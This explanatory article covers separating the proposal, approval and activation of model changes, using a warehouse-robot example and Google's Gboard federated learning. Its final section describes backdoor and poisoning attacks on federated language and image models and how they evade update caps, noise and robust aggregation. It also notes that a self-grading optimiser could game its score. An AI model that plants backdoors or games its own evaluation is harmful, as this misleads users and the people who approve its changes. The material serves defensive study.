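# Separating the proposal of model changes from their approval and activation in deployed AI systems

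## What it means to separate proposing, approving and activating a model change

A machine-learning model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as a camera image into an output such as "obstacle ahead". Developers usually fix the weights before a product ships, but the conditions in which it works change afterwards. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 70 works on learning inside very small devices. The data may change once, at installation, as when a user records a personal wake word, or keep drifting, as when a pressure sensor's readings shift with its environment. A device is in a good position to detect such a change and can often compute a correction itself, but many designs leave someone else to decide whether the correction should take effect, and for whom.

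Such designs divide control over a model change into three powers. Proposal is the power to put forward a candidate version, which doesn't change what users receive. Approval is the power to decide that this particular candidate may be released. Activation is the power to make an approved version start running on a given device. In a fleet of warehouse robots, for example, a robot might propose a change, the manufacturer's release board might approve it, and the warehouse operator might activate it on a Sunday night. A party that can only propose can waste the board's time but cannot alter the fleet. The board can approve a version that the operator never activates. The operator can decide whether and when to activate a version, but only if the board has approved it.

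*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) draws similar distinctions for high-risk automation in general. An approval affirms a request, but a later component may still decline to carry it out. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that permission to store an update on a device also differs from permission to activate it. A robot can therefore store a new version for days while it drives with the old one.

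### One change, step by step

Suppose a manufacturer runs 400 robots in twelve warehouses, all with the same obstacle detector. At one site, afternoon sun through the skylights makes bright patches on the polished floor. The detector reports these patches as obstacles, and the robots stop. Each time, a worker presses a "clear" button, the robot drives on, and its software stores the image with the label "no obstacle". After two weeks, one robot has a few hundred such images and trains a small correction to the detector on them overnight. That correction is the candidate, and it has not yet changed how any robot operates.

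It may already contain a fault that nobody at the site can see. High-visibility vests are also bright patches, and the stored images include very few people.

The manufacturer's build system first packages the candidate by freezing the correction into a file and recording the file's hash (a fingerprint that changes if any byte does), the detector version the correction modifies and the image-processing code it expects. An engineer may then find that the correction assumes a camera driver that a third of the fleet lacks. The robot could not have discovered this because its own driver is compatible. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, simulated upgrades to a robot arm and estimated that checks on interfaces and permissions alone would stop half of the faulty candidates. Packaging also determines what a later rollback must restore. Restoring an old model can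 require restoring old data transformations too, so *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) treats the whole configuration as the thing to roll back.

An evaluation team then runs the file on images the robot did not choose, taken from all twelve warehouses and including night shifts, wet floors and people in vests. This test should reveal the vest fault. Testing a whole version can also reveal faults that a limit on single actions misses. Qin and colleagues describe a grasping skill whose new version succeeds more often, squeezes 40% harder and skips an alignment check. Each grasp stays under the force limit, but the procedure for recovering from a failed grasp depended on that check. Six of the 24 faulty candidates in one of their experiments followed this pattern.

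The release board has to decide whether the test results are good enough. It can reject a candidate that makes fewer false stops but is slightly worse at detecting people, or ask for images that the test set lacks. It can also notice that a blind over the skylight would solve the problem. The board adds little if its members built the candidate. *ContextNest* (2026), a system for governing the documents that AI agents read, has a mode in which the author of a version cannot publish it. The server enforces this rule, so tampering with the user interface cannot bypass it.

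The board decides on one exact file. A release officer signs that file with a private key, and each robot checks the signature before installing it. This check catches a file that somebody swapped after the tests.

### Shadow mode, and what comes after it

A few robots now run the candidate in shadow mode. The candidate receives the live camera images and logs what it would have reported, while the old detector still steers the robots. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this with an A/B test, where the new version handles a share of the users or traffic.

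Shadow mode adds the live input and all the software between the sensor and the model. Hospitals call it a silent trial. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports one from Toronto in which that software mattered a great deal. The model looked at kidney ultrasounds of infants and predicted which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. It reached an AUROC of 0.90 on images held back from the original dataset. AUROC is the probability that the model ranks a random obstructed kidney above a random healthy one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing. On new patients, with its output hidden from clinicians, the model scored 0.50 and flagged all 523 kidneys as obstructed.

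The new patients were younger, so the team gave the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney as extra inputs. The score rose to 0.51. Most of the problem was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Once the team converted the new images to JPEGs, the same model scored 0.85. A test set drawn from the original data could hardly have revealed this, because its images were JPEGs too.

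In the robot-arm simulations, shadow mode revealed 40% of the faults detected in the pre-activation trials, including every case of unstable retrying, which appeared only under live timing. For models that serve many users at once, another reason to copy live requests to a candidate is that a fixed test batch does not reproduce real loads or prompt lengths (*Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning*, 2026).

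The order of the steps can vary. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a system in Britain's National Health Service that evaluators first ran in shadow mode. They used the results to choose its settings and prepare its safety case, so the silent phase supplied evidence for approval. Practice in medicine remains uneven, and the scoping review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that silent evaluation still lacks a standard method.

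Shadow mode can't show what happens when the robot doesn't stop at patches of sun, because the old detector still controls the robot and every image the candidate receives comes from a robot that stops. To find out, the manufacturer has to let the candidate control some robots, so it activates the new version on ten. These robots now reach the next junction earlier and meet forklifts they didn't encounter before. Faults caused by the model's own effect on its surroundings can appear for the first time in this trial. The candidate must stay frozen throughout because, as *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) warns, if it keeps learning, the version under observation is no longer the version that passed the tests.

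Activation on the remaining 390 robots follows in stages because some faults are too rare to show up on ten robots in a week. Monitoring continues after that because conditions change, such as when the sun is lower in December. If something goes wrong, the operator returns the fleet to the old detector. This rollback cannot undo damage such as a crushed pallet, and it can also fail. In simulations by Qin and colleagues, about 80% of rollbacks restored a safe working state.

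### Four things a change can alter

The robot's correction could have taken several forms, and they call for different amounts of control.

The change could have been local state, in the form of a private map of where this robot encounters glare. The map wouldn't affect how anyone else's robot behaves, and deleting it would undo the change. A wake word that a user records is also local state.

A model change may alter only a setting, such as the confidence score above which a detection counts as an obstacle. Raising that threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 requires no retraining, but it causes the system to discard every real obstacle that the detector scores at 0.6.

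A third possibility is a small add-on to the weights. In LoRA, a common technique, the original weight matrix *W* stays fixed and training produces two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, so that the model computes with *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers, while an add-on of rank 8 (*B* with eight columns, *A* with eight rows) holds 16,000. An operator can restore the old model by removing the add-on.

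Finally, the manufacturer could retrain the released model itself, the one version that all 400 robots share.

The approval a change needs should depend more on its scope than on its size, which is a poor guide to harm. Scope means which devices, users and tasks behave differently afterwards. The threshold is a single number, but sending it to the whole fleet can make 400 robots worse at seeing people, while the private glare map may fill many megabytes and affect only one machine. Scope is also harder to determine than size. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* treats as an open problem how to confine an update meant for one task when its effects reach others. Scope can even grow after a change is activated. If a server starts copying one robot's glare map to its neighbours, the map is no longer local state and needs the same approval as a shared change.

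Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026), in *Governed Self-Improvement for a Local-First Security Analyzer*, describe Tantular Cyber, a tool that scans program code for security flaws and uses a small language model to explain what it finds. In a small experiment, they tried a shorter prompt, which left the model's weights unchanged. The model's advice on fixing the flaw went from sound to unsound in 12 of 80 paired samples and improved in none. They plan to try future changes in order from prompts to LoRA to direct edits of the weights, starting with those that need the fewest resources. Every kind of change must pass the same checks and get the same human approval.

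### The case for separation, and its price

A learner on a device has data only from that device. The warehouse robot has no images from the other eleven sites, and its labels come from whoever pressed the button. Pavan and colleagues list scarce labels among the basic constraints of such learning, and add that "validation cannot happen on-device". The correction can also fit the model to the disturbance that prompted it. If contractors had scaffolding under the skylights during those two weeks, the candidate has learned the effects of the scaffolding. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) raises this danger for any model updated in response to shifting data.

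Anyone who controls the data a learner receives, whether or not they are an attacker, also influences what it learns. For example, a worker who is behind schedule and presses "clear" at every stop without looking teaches the robot to ignore real obstacles.

The shorter Tantular prompt seemed to help on the measure it was meant to improve. The share of explanations that cited only code the model had been shown rose from 45 of 80 (0.56) to 52 of 72 (0.72). But the scoring rule left out eight explanations that cited nothing, and counting them as failures gives 52 of 80 (0.65). An optimiser that graded itself by the published score could have kept raising it by citing less. The project rejected the prompt under a rule fixed in advance, because the prompt damaged the repair advice. For later changes, Ghifiardi and Rachman propose that the proposer see only development examples while an independent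 evaluator holds the test data, under the principle that "the loop never grades itself". They have not yet run this loop, so the design is untested.

Separation also reduces how much anyone has to trust the learner. *Protected Cores Are Not Enough* (2026), which deals with AI-proposed revisions to formal specifications, leaves the AI outside the trusted computing base, the set of components whose failure would break the system's guarantees. The guarantee then depends on the component that decides, not on the proposer's competence. This works only if the deciding component has evidence of its own. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that holds signing keys. If the box accepts any request whose credentials and approvals all come from the client, it contributes no independent judgement. Nor does a release board that reads only the robot's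 own report.

Requiring approval delays repairs. While the board deliberates, the robots keep halting in sunlight, which is a nuisance. If the detector instead missed real obstacles under the skylights, the delay would be dangerous, because the robots would keep running with a known fault until the board approved the repair. A sensible design lets the site slow the robots or take them out of service at once without the board's approval, since that only restricts what they do. Waiting can also make the evidence less reliable, because the old and new versions are compared on data that change over time.

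Checks may also reduce performance. In the study by Qin and colleagues, arms that took every upgrade unchecked completed 72.9% of their tasks, compared with 67.4% for arms with the full set of checks. By the final round, though, the unchecked arms had an unsafe-activation rate of 60%, while the checked arms had no unsafe activations in any round. The gap in task success is smaller than the variation between runs of the unchecked version, and the results come from simulation with deliberately faulty candidates, so they give only a rough idea of how much performance a real fleet would lose.

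### Power over the rules and the keys

An organisation chart can show three separate powers when one person holds them all. To check for this, Wu and colleagues propose taking one consequential action, listing every route by which it could happen, including maintenance and recovery, and recording which independently controlled parties each route requires. The smallest groups able to carry out the action hold the real power over it. In their worked example, a signing device normally needs one party to issue the command and another to accept it, but a third party that controls firmware updates can install maintenance software and produce the signature alone.

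The paper then applies the method to a signing device from Havenlon, the company its authors work for. The ordinary route needs five parties: a Linux computer that sends the command, the holders of a user's key and a cloud service's key, a chip that checks both their signatures, and a second chip that signs. But the Linux computer can also send a message that replaces the certificates the first chip uses to check signatures, and the inspected code showed no separate approval for this. After installing its own certificates, the computer can supply both signatures itself, so signing needs only three parties, the computer and the two chips. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. Its result comes from source code and design documents, so it does not establish what a device in the field would do.

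An engineer who can edit the list of keys the robots accept has power over every release, even though their name appears on no approval. So does anyone who can lower the evaluation's pass mark. If the board requires two votes out of three but one administrator can reset all three passwords, the board counts as one party because that administrator could cast both votes alone.

The remedy is to require approval for the rules themselves. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) describes a system in which language-model agents propose actions, a rule engine decides on them, and a separate component issues the token for each action. The agents cannot write to the rule store, and two people in different roles must sign any policy before it takes effect.

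Routine software can also have the power to activate a model change, and this is easy to overlook. While Ghifiardi and Rachman were comparing models, Ollama, the program that loaded the models on their machine, ran an automatic compatibility migration. It switched two of the models to new weight files partway through the test, without any action by an operator. Those two models' early answers came from the old files and their later answers from the new ones.

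## Google's keyboard: phones contribute training, engineers release the model

Gboard, Google's keyboard app for phones, suggests the next word, corrects typos and offers web searches related to what the user is writing. The most useful data for improving it is what people type, which is also some of the most private data on a phone. Google introduced federated learning around 2016 to train shared models on this data without collecting it.

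A phone running Gboard contributes only a small adjustment to a model it shares with millions of other phones, whereas the warehouse robot trained a whole candidate on its own. A Google server combines the phones' adjustments. Thousands of repetitions of this process produce a candidate, which engineers at Google can release or drop.

### One round of training

*Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes the system that ran this training. At the time, the system served about 10 million active phones a day. An engineer defines a task, meaning a computation and its settings, and the server runs it in rounds. A round for Gboard's next-word model took two to three minutes.

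A phone contacts the server only when it is idle, charging and on Wi-Fi or another unmetered network, so that training doesn't drain the battery or use up mobile data. To start a round, the server picks a few hundred of the connected phones and tells the others when to try again. Because 6% to 10% of phones drop out on average, it picks about 30% more than it needs.

Google wants phones to take part anonymously, so the server can't check who owns them. It relies instead on device attestation, an Android mechanism for confirming that a phone and its app are genuine. This gives some protection against compromised phones that send harmful updates. It doesn't protect against groups of people who deliberately type nonsense on genuine phones, a threat that Bonawitz and colleagues mention but don't address.

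In the next step, configuration, the server sends each selected phone the model's current weights and a plan that specifies details such as which stored examples to use and how many passes to make over them. The phone trains on its own examples, which slightly changes its copy of the weights.

In the reporting phase, the phone sends back the difference between the old weights and the new ones. The server waits a limited time for these reports. In one group of phones, 75% of sessions ended with a successful report, while 22% finished the training but reported too late to count. If too few phones report, the server abandons the round and leaves the shared model unchanged.

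Otherwise the server combines the reports by federated averaging, which gives more weight to phones that used more data. Let *w* be the shared model at the start of the round, *w*ₖ the model that phone *k* ended up with, and *n*ₖ the amount of data it trained on. Then

new model = *w* + Σ *n*ₖ(*w*ₖ − *w*) / Σ *n*ₖ

For example, a model weight might start at 0.50. One phone trains on 10 batches of text and changes it to 0.70, and another trains on 30 batches and changes it to 0.54. Weighting each phone's change by its number of batches gives a new value of 0.50 + (10 × 0.20 + 30 × 0.04) / 40 = 0.58. An unweighted average would give 0.62.

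In the basic version, the server briefly holds each phone's update in memory, and an update can reveal something about the text used to compute it. Secure aggregation is an optional addition that lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. With two phones, for example, the phones agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Each upload then looks random, but the secret number cancels when the server adds the two together. The full protocol works for hundreds of phones and can still recover the sum if some of them drop out partway. The work required grows with the square of the number of phones, so the server runs the protocol on separate groups and then adds up the group totals without secure aggregation.

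### Approving the task and approving the model

An engineer can't send a training task straight to the phones. The server accepts a task only under four conditions:

- The engineer must have built it from auditable code that colleagues have reviewed.
- It must come with its own tests and pass them in simulation.
- The resources it consumes during testing must stay within a range that is safe for the phones it will run on.
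- Its tests must pass, in an Android emulator, on every version of the TensorFlow runtime that the task claims to support. (The runtime is the software that executes the model on the phone.)

The last condition matters because a phone's runtime may be many months older than the one the engineer used. About every three months, Google encountered an incompatibility it could fix by rewriting the task's computation. Incompatibilities that needed a complex workaround were slightly less frequent.

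All four conditions protect the phones. A task that passes them is unlikely to crash a phone or exhaust its memory, but it may still produce a useless model. The server can't check for that because the model doesn't exist yet. A failed experiment doesn't change anyone's suggestions, so engineers can launch or end several experiments a day.

That is true because training and use are separate. During a training round, a phone holds the candidate model's current weights and computes with them, but the candidate supplies none of the suggestions on its screen. Once training ends, Google evaluates the model in live A/B tests. Each test is a limited activation, so someone has to approve it before anyone can approve the general release.

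Yang, Andrew and colleagues (2018) describe an early case in *Applied Federated Learning*. Google wanted Gboard to display fewer useless search suggestions. An existing model proposed searches, and a new model, trained on phones' records of what people had clicked or ignored, decided which of them to show. The engineers never saw those records. They tested the design on synthetic data and a handful of donated or invented examples, and after training they inspected the model's weights. They could do this because the model was a logistic regression, a simple formula in which each weight shows how much one feature counts. The weights looked sensible. One feature had a weight of zero over most of its range, which showed the engineers that they had set the range too wide, and they corrected this in later versions.

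Based on the inspection, they tried the model on live users, where it did well but not as well as in training. At one setting, the click-through rate (the share of displayed suggestions that people click) rose 17.4% on the phones used in training, with 88.8% of the clicks retained. Among live users, it rose 14.5%, with 77.1% of the clicks retained. Yang and colleagues suspect that the training phones were unrepresentative. Training required 2 GB of memory, Wi-Fi and a charger, while the released model ran on every phone in the chosen locales. Many of the phones that trained during the American daytime were in and around India, where Android often came preset to US English.

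The metrics also weren't enough to decide which model to release. A second version raised the click-through rate by 25.6% but retained only 63.4% of the clicks, so it hid more bad suggestions but also more good ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much a missing suggestion matters to people, which no metric in the training loop could measure. A third version beat both, with a 51.5% rise and 82.0% of clicks retained. The paper's system diagram includes the note "trained models are deployed manually to clients."

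This division extended beyond one feature. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) lists the usual steps after training as manual quality assurance, a live A/B test and a staged rollout. The application's owner sets this process, which is usually the same for a model trained in a data centre. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) describes a separation within training as well. By 2023, a team outside Gboard ran the federated learning service, and authorised engineers could see the model only after the service had combined a round's updates.

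Next-word prediction was an early success for federated learning. Bonawitz and colleagues report a model with about 1.4 million weights, trained for 3,000 rounds over five days on 600 million sentences from 1.5 million users. Its top-1 recall, roughly how often its first suggestion was the word the person typed next, was 16.4%, up from 13.0% for the older model, which relied on counts of short word sequences. It only matched the training metrics of a similar network that Google had trained on its servers with other data, but it beat both models in live tests. These models are small by today's standards, and the result is now mainly of historical interest.

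### Trusting the server

Averaging doesn't guarantee privacy, because the model may still memorise a phrase that only one participant types. Google therefore uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can influence the trained model. The system caps the size of each contribution and adds random noise calibrated to that cap.

Google states the strength of this protection as a budget, ρ, measured in zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP). A smaller ρ means better protection. Suppose an attacker knows what everyone else contributed, sees every version of the model that leaves the system, and has to guess whether one particular phone's data went into it. With bell-curve noise, the attacker could be right at most about 71% of the time at ρ = 0.641 and about 63% at ρ = 0.215, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A real attacker would know far less and guess less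 accurately.

In February 2022, Google released the first Gboard model with a formal guarantee of this kind, a Spanish model with ρ = 0.81. *Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that Google had launched more than thirty such models by 2024. But the guarantee depended on Google's server adding the noise, and nobody outside Google could examine what the server did, although a determined phone owner could examine the software on the phone.

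### The 2026 system

In September 2026, Google published a design that addresses this by moving the training off the phones (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*). A phone now uploads its training examples in encrypted form instead of an adjustment to the weights. This seems to give up the original promise that the data would stay on the phone. The new promise is that only a program published in advance can ever decrypt the examples.

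The promise depends on trusted execution environments, a feature of some AMD and Intel server processors. The processor encrypts a running program's memory so that the machine's operator can't read it, and signs a statement identifying the code that is running. The server now has to show the phone what code it runs, whereas the 2019 system required the phone to show that it was genuine.

Google first writes the training program and puts its full text into an access policy, together with hashes of the software that will execute it. Google signs the policy and publishes it in a transparency log, a public record where anyone can see new entries and nobody can remove one unnoticed. Before uploading, a phone checks that the log contains both the policy and the software of the key service, which holds the decryption keys and itself runs inside a trusted execution environment. The phone then encrypts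 its examples and ties them cryptographically to that policy. When a server requests the keys, the key service compares the server's code with the policy and withholds the keys if they differ.

Google therefore can't decide later to use the data for something else. A training program outside the policy would need a new policy, a new public entry and new uploads. But one policy can cover several versions of the processing software. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same key service applied to usage statistics, and explains that this lets Google update the software without changing the policy each time. The phone's check then in effect approves every listed version in advance.

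The program text can include the privacy limit. In Daly and colleagues' example policy, the program calculates its privacy loss and stops with an error if ρ would exceed 0.58. The system also has to prevent repeated runs, because somebody who saw several results for the same round, each with fresh noise, could average out the noise. Suppose a program releases a version of the model every 10 rounds and crashes in round 206. It may resume from the state saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because that would release the result of round 200 a second time.

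Collecting the data first also improves the training. The old server had to take whichever phones were charging, so phones that were often available contributed often. For a Japanese model, 38 days of training under the old system reached 8.5 million of 35.5 million available phones. The new system gathered 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. For an English model, the old system let one phone contribute up to eight times in 5,000 rounds, sometimes only 561 rounds apart. The new system could plan the whole schedule, so each phone contributed at most three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. Noise has to hide a phone's total contribution, so less is needed when contributions are fewer and more widely spaced. To reach the same privacy budget of 0.232, the old system would have needed nearly twice as much noise (a multiplier of 9.54 instead of 5.16).

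Google then ran a live A/B test, with 3.5 million devices in each arm, on an English model that helps Gboard correct and complete words and predict the next one. The best model from the new system had a privacy budget of 0.215 and took three weeks to train, compared with 0.641 and two months for the production model. There was no meaningful difference in typing speed or in the share of Gboard's suggested words that people changed.

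Users got stronger privacy with no measured decline in typing performance, though this result comes from Google's own test and from the best of several arms. The threefold gain is also relative to one production model. Google had already launched a US English next-word model at ρ = 0.25 in June 2023, using a different method of training and accounting. The biggest change since then is that outsiders can now check how the noise is added. So far, the new system has trained models of up to 10 million weights, far fewer than a chatbot has.

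### What the public log can and can't verify

Anyone can read the log and find every program that could process a phone's uploads. An auditor can rebuild the server software from its public source code, confirm that the hashes match, and check whether the program limits each phone's influence and adds the noise. Because phones accept only policies in the log, Google can't secretly give one group of users a weaker policy than everyone else.

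All of this concerns how Google uses the data. A log entry doesn't show that the resulting model predicts words well, so a program could satisfy every auditor and still train a poor model. The log may not even reveal what kind of model it is, because the operator can load settings and other information into the program while it runs, and these don't become public. *Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024), the design on which the 2026 system builds, mentions the structure and weights of a proprietary model as things that could be loaded this way. The privacy guarantee still holds, since the noise covers whatever the hidden parts do to one user's data.

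Even on privacy, the log makes a bad policy visible but doesn't prevent it. Google writes the program, signs the policy and writes the code that the phone uses to check both. An independent non-profit organisation runs the log, and the processor makers vouch for the hardware. Eichner and colleagues point out that a phone could also require an outside auditor's signature before uploading anything. That would give somebody other than Google real power to approve how the data is used, but according to the March 2025 revision of their paper, Google's production system didn't use this option. Without it, protection against a careless policy depends on somebody reading the log and objecting.

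Some of the system's promises still can't be checked. The timing of a computation and its pattern of memory access can leak information from a trusted execution environment, and the system doesn't yet prevent this. Deletion relies on keys that expire after a set period, but the key service has no trustworthy clock, so an operator could keep the data readable for longer than promised by supplying an old time.

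### Approving a model without seeing its data

The privacy protection also limits what the people who approve the model can investigate. When a conventional model makes a strange suggestion, an engineer can search the training data for the cause. Gboard's engineers can't, and the stronger the protection, the less any model can reveal about a single contribution. Secure aggregation similarly limits the older system, because engineers can't inspect a suspicious update when the server receives only sums. They could check a logistic regression by reading its weights, but that is hopeless for a network with millions of them.

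The remaining evidence is aggregate: scores on standard test sets, scores that phones compute on their own held-out data, and live tests. This is fairly strong evidence for a keyboard, because people type constantly, a bad suggestion delays them by only a second, and millions of devices make small average effects measurable. Insisting on reading private messages to improve on it would be an odd form of caution.

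Averages can still hide a problem that affects a small share of users. Suppose 1% of the users in a test write in a regional dialect, and the new model slows them down by 5%. Average typing speed then falls by only 0.05%, which approvers could easily judge neutral, although 35,000 of the 3.5 million people testing the new model have a noticeably worse keyboard. The approvers would find this only if they measured that group separately, and a system built to reveal little about its users makes such groups harder to identify.

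Google can easily undo a faulty release by returning phones to the previous model, but finding out what went wrong is harder. The key service stops a program from restarting from the beginning on uploads it has already used, and once the keys expire, nobody can decrypt those uploads. With keys that last 30 days and six days of collection, the program has 24 days to produce results. If users complain about the model two months later, the engineers can withdraw it and train another on new data, but they can't repeat the training that produced the fault.

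## Experiments with poisoned updates from devices

Gboard's engineers approve a model without seeing the text it was trained on or the update any single phone sent. Most phones send genuine updates, but somebody may have tampered with a few of them. Poisoning means feeding a model false training data or false updates to change what it learns. Data from honest users can also mislead a model, but an attacker can choose the error. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse at everything. A backdoor makes the model misbehave only on inputs the attacker has chosen, leaving its normal performance unchanged.

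### The 2018 experiment

In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues simulated attacks on two shared models. One model predicted the next word a person would type. The team trained it on a month of public Reddit posts, treating each of 83,293 users as a separate phone and picking 100 at random for each training round. The other sorted small photographs into ten classes, such as cars and birds, and ten of 100 participants trained it in each round.

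The attacker controlled everything on a compromised phone, including the training software, but nothing on the server. In the word task, the attacker wanted the model to complete a chosen sentence with a chosen word, for example "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". In the photograph task, the attacker wanted the model to label certain cars, such as green cars or cars in front of a striped wall, as birds.

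Training on false examples alone had little effect, because averaging dilutes one phone's update among all the others. But an attacker who controls the phone's software can also send a much larger update than normal, which still affects the model after averaging.

After one hostile participant took part in a single round, the model gave the attacker's answer on almost 100% of the chosen inputs, and its accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't change. This success rate, called backdoor accuracy, declined as honest participants continued the training. The green-car backdoor faded sooner than the striped-wall one, probably because honest participants had photographs of similar cars. Even a fairly weak word backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted early in training disappeared quickly, while those planted near the end tended to stay.

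An attacker who controls more phones takes part more often. In the word task, controlling eight of roughly 80,000 participants (0.01%) was enough for an average backdoor accuracy of 50%. An attacker who could falsify the text but not the software needed far more phones, though the paper gives the number as 400 in one place and 2.5% (about 2,000) in another.

The experiment favoured the attacker in some respects. For example, only the attacker had photographs with the backdoor feature. Bagdasaryan and colleagues also count an attack as successful if the backdoor works for a single round, because they assume that people use the model while it is still learning. Gboard's users only receive versions that engineers have frozen for release, so a backdoor there matters only if it is still present when a version is frozen. The attacker would have to influence the last part of the training, and backdoors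 inserted then also last longest.

### Why an accuracy test misses a backdoor

An accuracy test averages over ordinary inputs, and a backdoor affects almost none of them. Green cars appear in 30 of the dataset's 60,000 photographs, so a test set of 10,000 with the same mix would contain five. A model that labeled all five as birds would lose 0.05 percentage points of accuracy, too small a drop to notice.

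The word model's test set consisted of 5,034 Reddit posts. If the attacker's sentence occurs once in a million posts, the chance that the test set includes it is about 0.5%. A live A/B test covers far more text and might well include the sentence, but one odd suggestion wouldn't change the average typing speed. Bagdasaryan and colleagues write that the usual metrics measure how well a model has learned its main task, "but not what *else* it has learned." When they planted ten backdoors in the word model at once, its ordinary accuracy fell by less than 1%.

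In the warehouse example, the evaluation team could find the vest fault because somebody might guess that a vest looks like a patch of sunlight, but an attacker can choose a feature that nobody would guess.

### Capping the size of an update

One defence is to shrink every update longer than a fixed length *S* before averaging them. Length here means the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the weights.

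Suppose the server averages 100 updates in each round, gives them equal weight and caps the size of each at *S*. One device can then move the average by at most *S*/100 per round. If it takes part in all of 1,000 rounds and always pushes in the same direction, it can move the model by up to 1,000 × *S*/100 = 10*S*, so the cap slows an attacker down without limiting the total change.

How often a device takes part therefore matters as much as the cap. If the server picks its 100 devices at random from 10 million, a given phone will on average take part 0.01 times in 1,000 rounds, so its expected push is at most *S*/10,000. An attacker who owns 1% of the phones, however, has one in the average round and gets the full 10*S* back. In general, the expected ceiling is

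number of rounds × hostile share of devices × *S*

Picking more devices per round doesn't lower the maximum effect of poisoned updates, because each device counts for less but more hostile ones take part. The actual effect is usually smaller, since updates from honest devices with relevant data counteract the poisoned ones.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested a cap on the length of each device's update to a model that reads handwritten digits. The data came from 3,383 people, 30 of whom took part in each round, and the attacker wanted the model to read sevens by certain writers as ones. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. With one hostile device in every round, a cap of 3 largely stopped the attack and had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, even though the attacker knew the cap. A cap of 5 didn't stop it,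 but adding a small amount of random noise helped. The attack also weakened when fewer than 1% of the devices were hostile. Sun and colleagues add that an attacker who plans across several rounds might do better.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had less success with the same two measures. In a test with 1,000 participants per round, 50 of them hostile, the backdoor still worked for some sentences. Caps and noise strong enough to stop it also badly damaged the model's ordinary predictions. The task may explain part of the disagreement. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), a cap reduced backdoor accuracy on photographs from 90% to 26%. It was less effective on text, which is what a keyboard learns from, and left backdoor accuracy between 60% and 70% on Reddit comments.

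A server can also replace the plain average with a rule that is less sensitive to extreme updates. It can take the median of the proposed changes to each weight, or use a trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging. Another rule, Krum, selects the single update closest to its neighbours. These rules rely on honest devices sending similar updates, which they often don't when people's data differ. Even without an attack, using the median lowered the accuracy of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' word model from 19.3% to 16.2%. Krum made their attack easier, because honest updates were so scattered that a hostile one could be placed where Krum would select it as typical. All three rules also require the server to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from it.

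### Rare inputs

Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) replied to Sun and colleagues in *Attack of the Tails*, using backdoors based on inputs that hardly any honest device holds. One backdoor made an image model label planes in Southwest Airlines colours as trucks, and another made a language model complete sentences about Athens with negative words. Such backdoors survived limits on update size, added noise and Krum when 0.5% to 1% of devices were hostile. Some of the attacks needed only false training examples and no tampering with the software.

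The two results are compatible. Sun and colleagues let honest users hold correctly labelled sevens written by the targeted writers, so honest training could repair the damage. When almost nobody has examples of the chosen input, honest training does little to undo the attack, and small updates are enough for it to succeed. Wang and colleagues don't claim that their attacks defeat every possible defence.

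They also prove that detecting a backdoor in a finished model is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every possible model. Particular backdoors may still be easy to find, but *SoK* (Wingarz, Lauscher and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI on phones and other edge devices, also describes backdoors as hard to detect in practice once training has finished.

Wang and colleagues found that filters that remove suspicious updates also exclude honest people whose data are unusual, so the shared model learns less from the people it already serves worst. A more recent defence, *FedSurrogate* (2026), tries to avoid this by replacing only the suspicious layers of an update with those of a similar, trusted participant and keeping the rest.

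### How many hostile devices are realistic?

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) objects that much of this research gives attackers implausible resources. Leading papers on untargeted attacks assumed that up to 25% of devices were hostile, and papers on defences assumed up to 50%. For Gboard, with about a billion installations, 25% would mean 250 million phones. The paper treats 0.1% of devices as a practical upper limit for attackers who only falsify data, and 0.01% for those who also control the training software.

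Even 0.01% of a billion is 100,000 phones. At the paper's estimate of $25 per phone, buying them would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also need engineers to keep the hostile software compatible with an app that changes often. People with that kind of access to phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords.

Within these limits, untargeted attacks did modest damage. With plain averaging, hostile software on 0.01% of devices reduced accuracy on the photograph task from 86.6% to 82.9%. With a cap on update size, the loss stayed below one percentage point even when 1% of devices were hostile. Shejwalkar and colleagues also ran a slow attack over 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of devices hostile, for which the formula above gives a ceiling of 5*S*. The capped model lost a little under 5% in accuracy, while a trimmed mean and a variant of Krum that averages several updates lost nothing.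 They conclude that a simple cap is enough against untargeted poisoning in ordinary production use.

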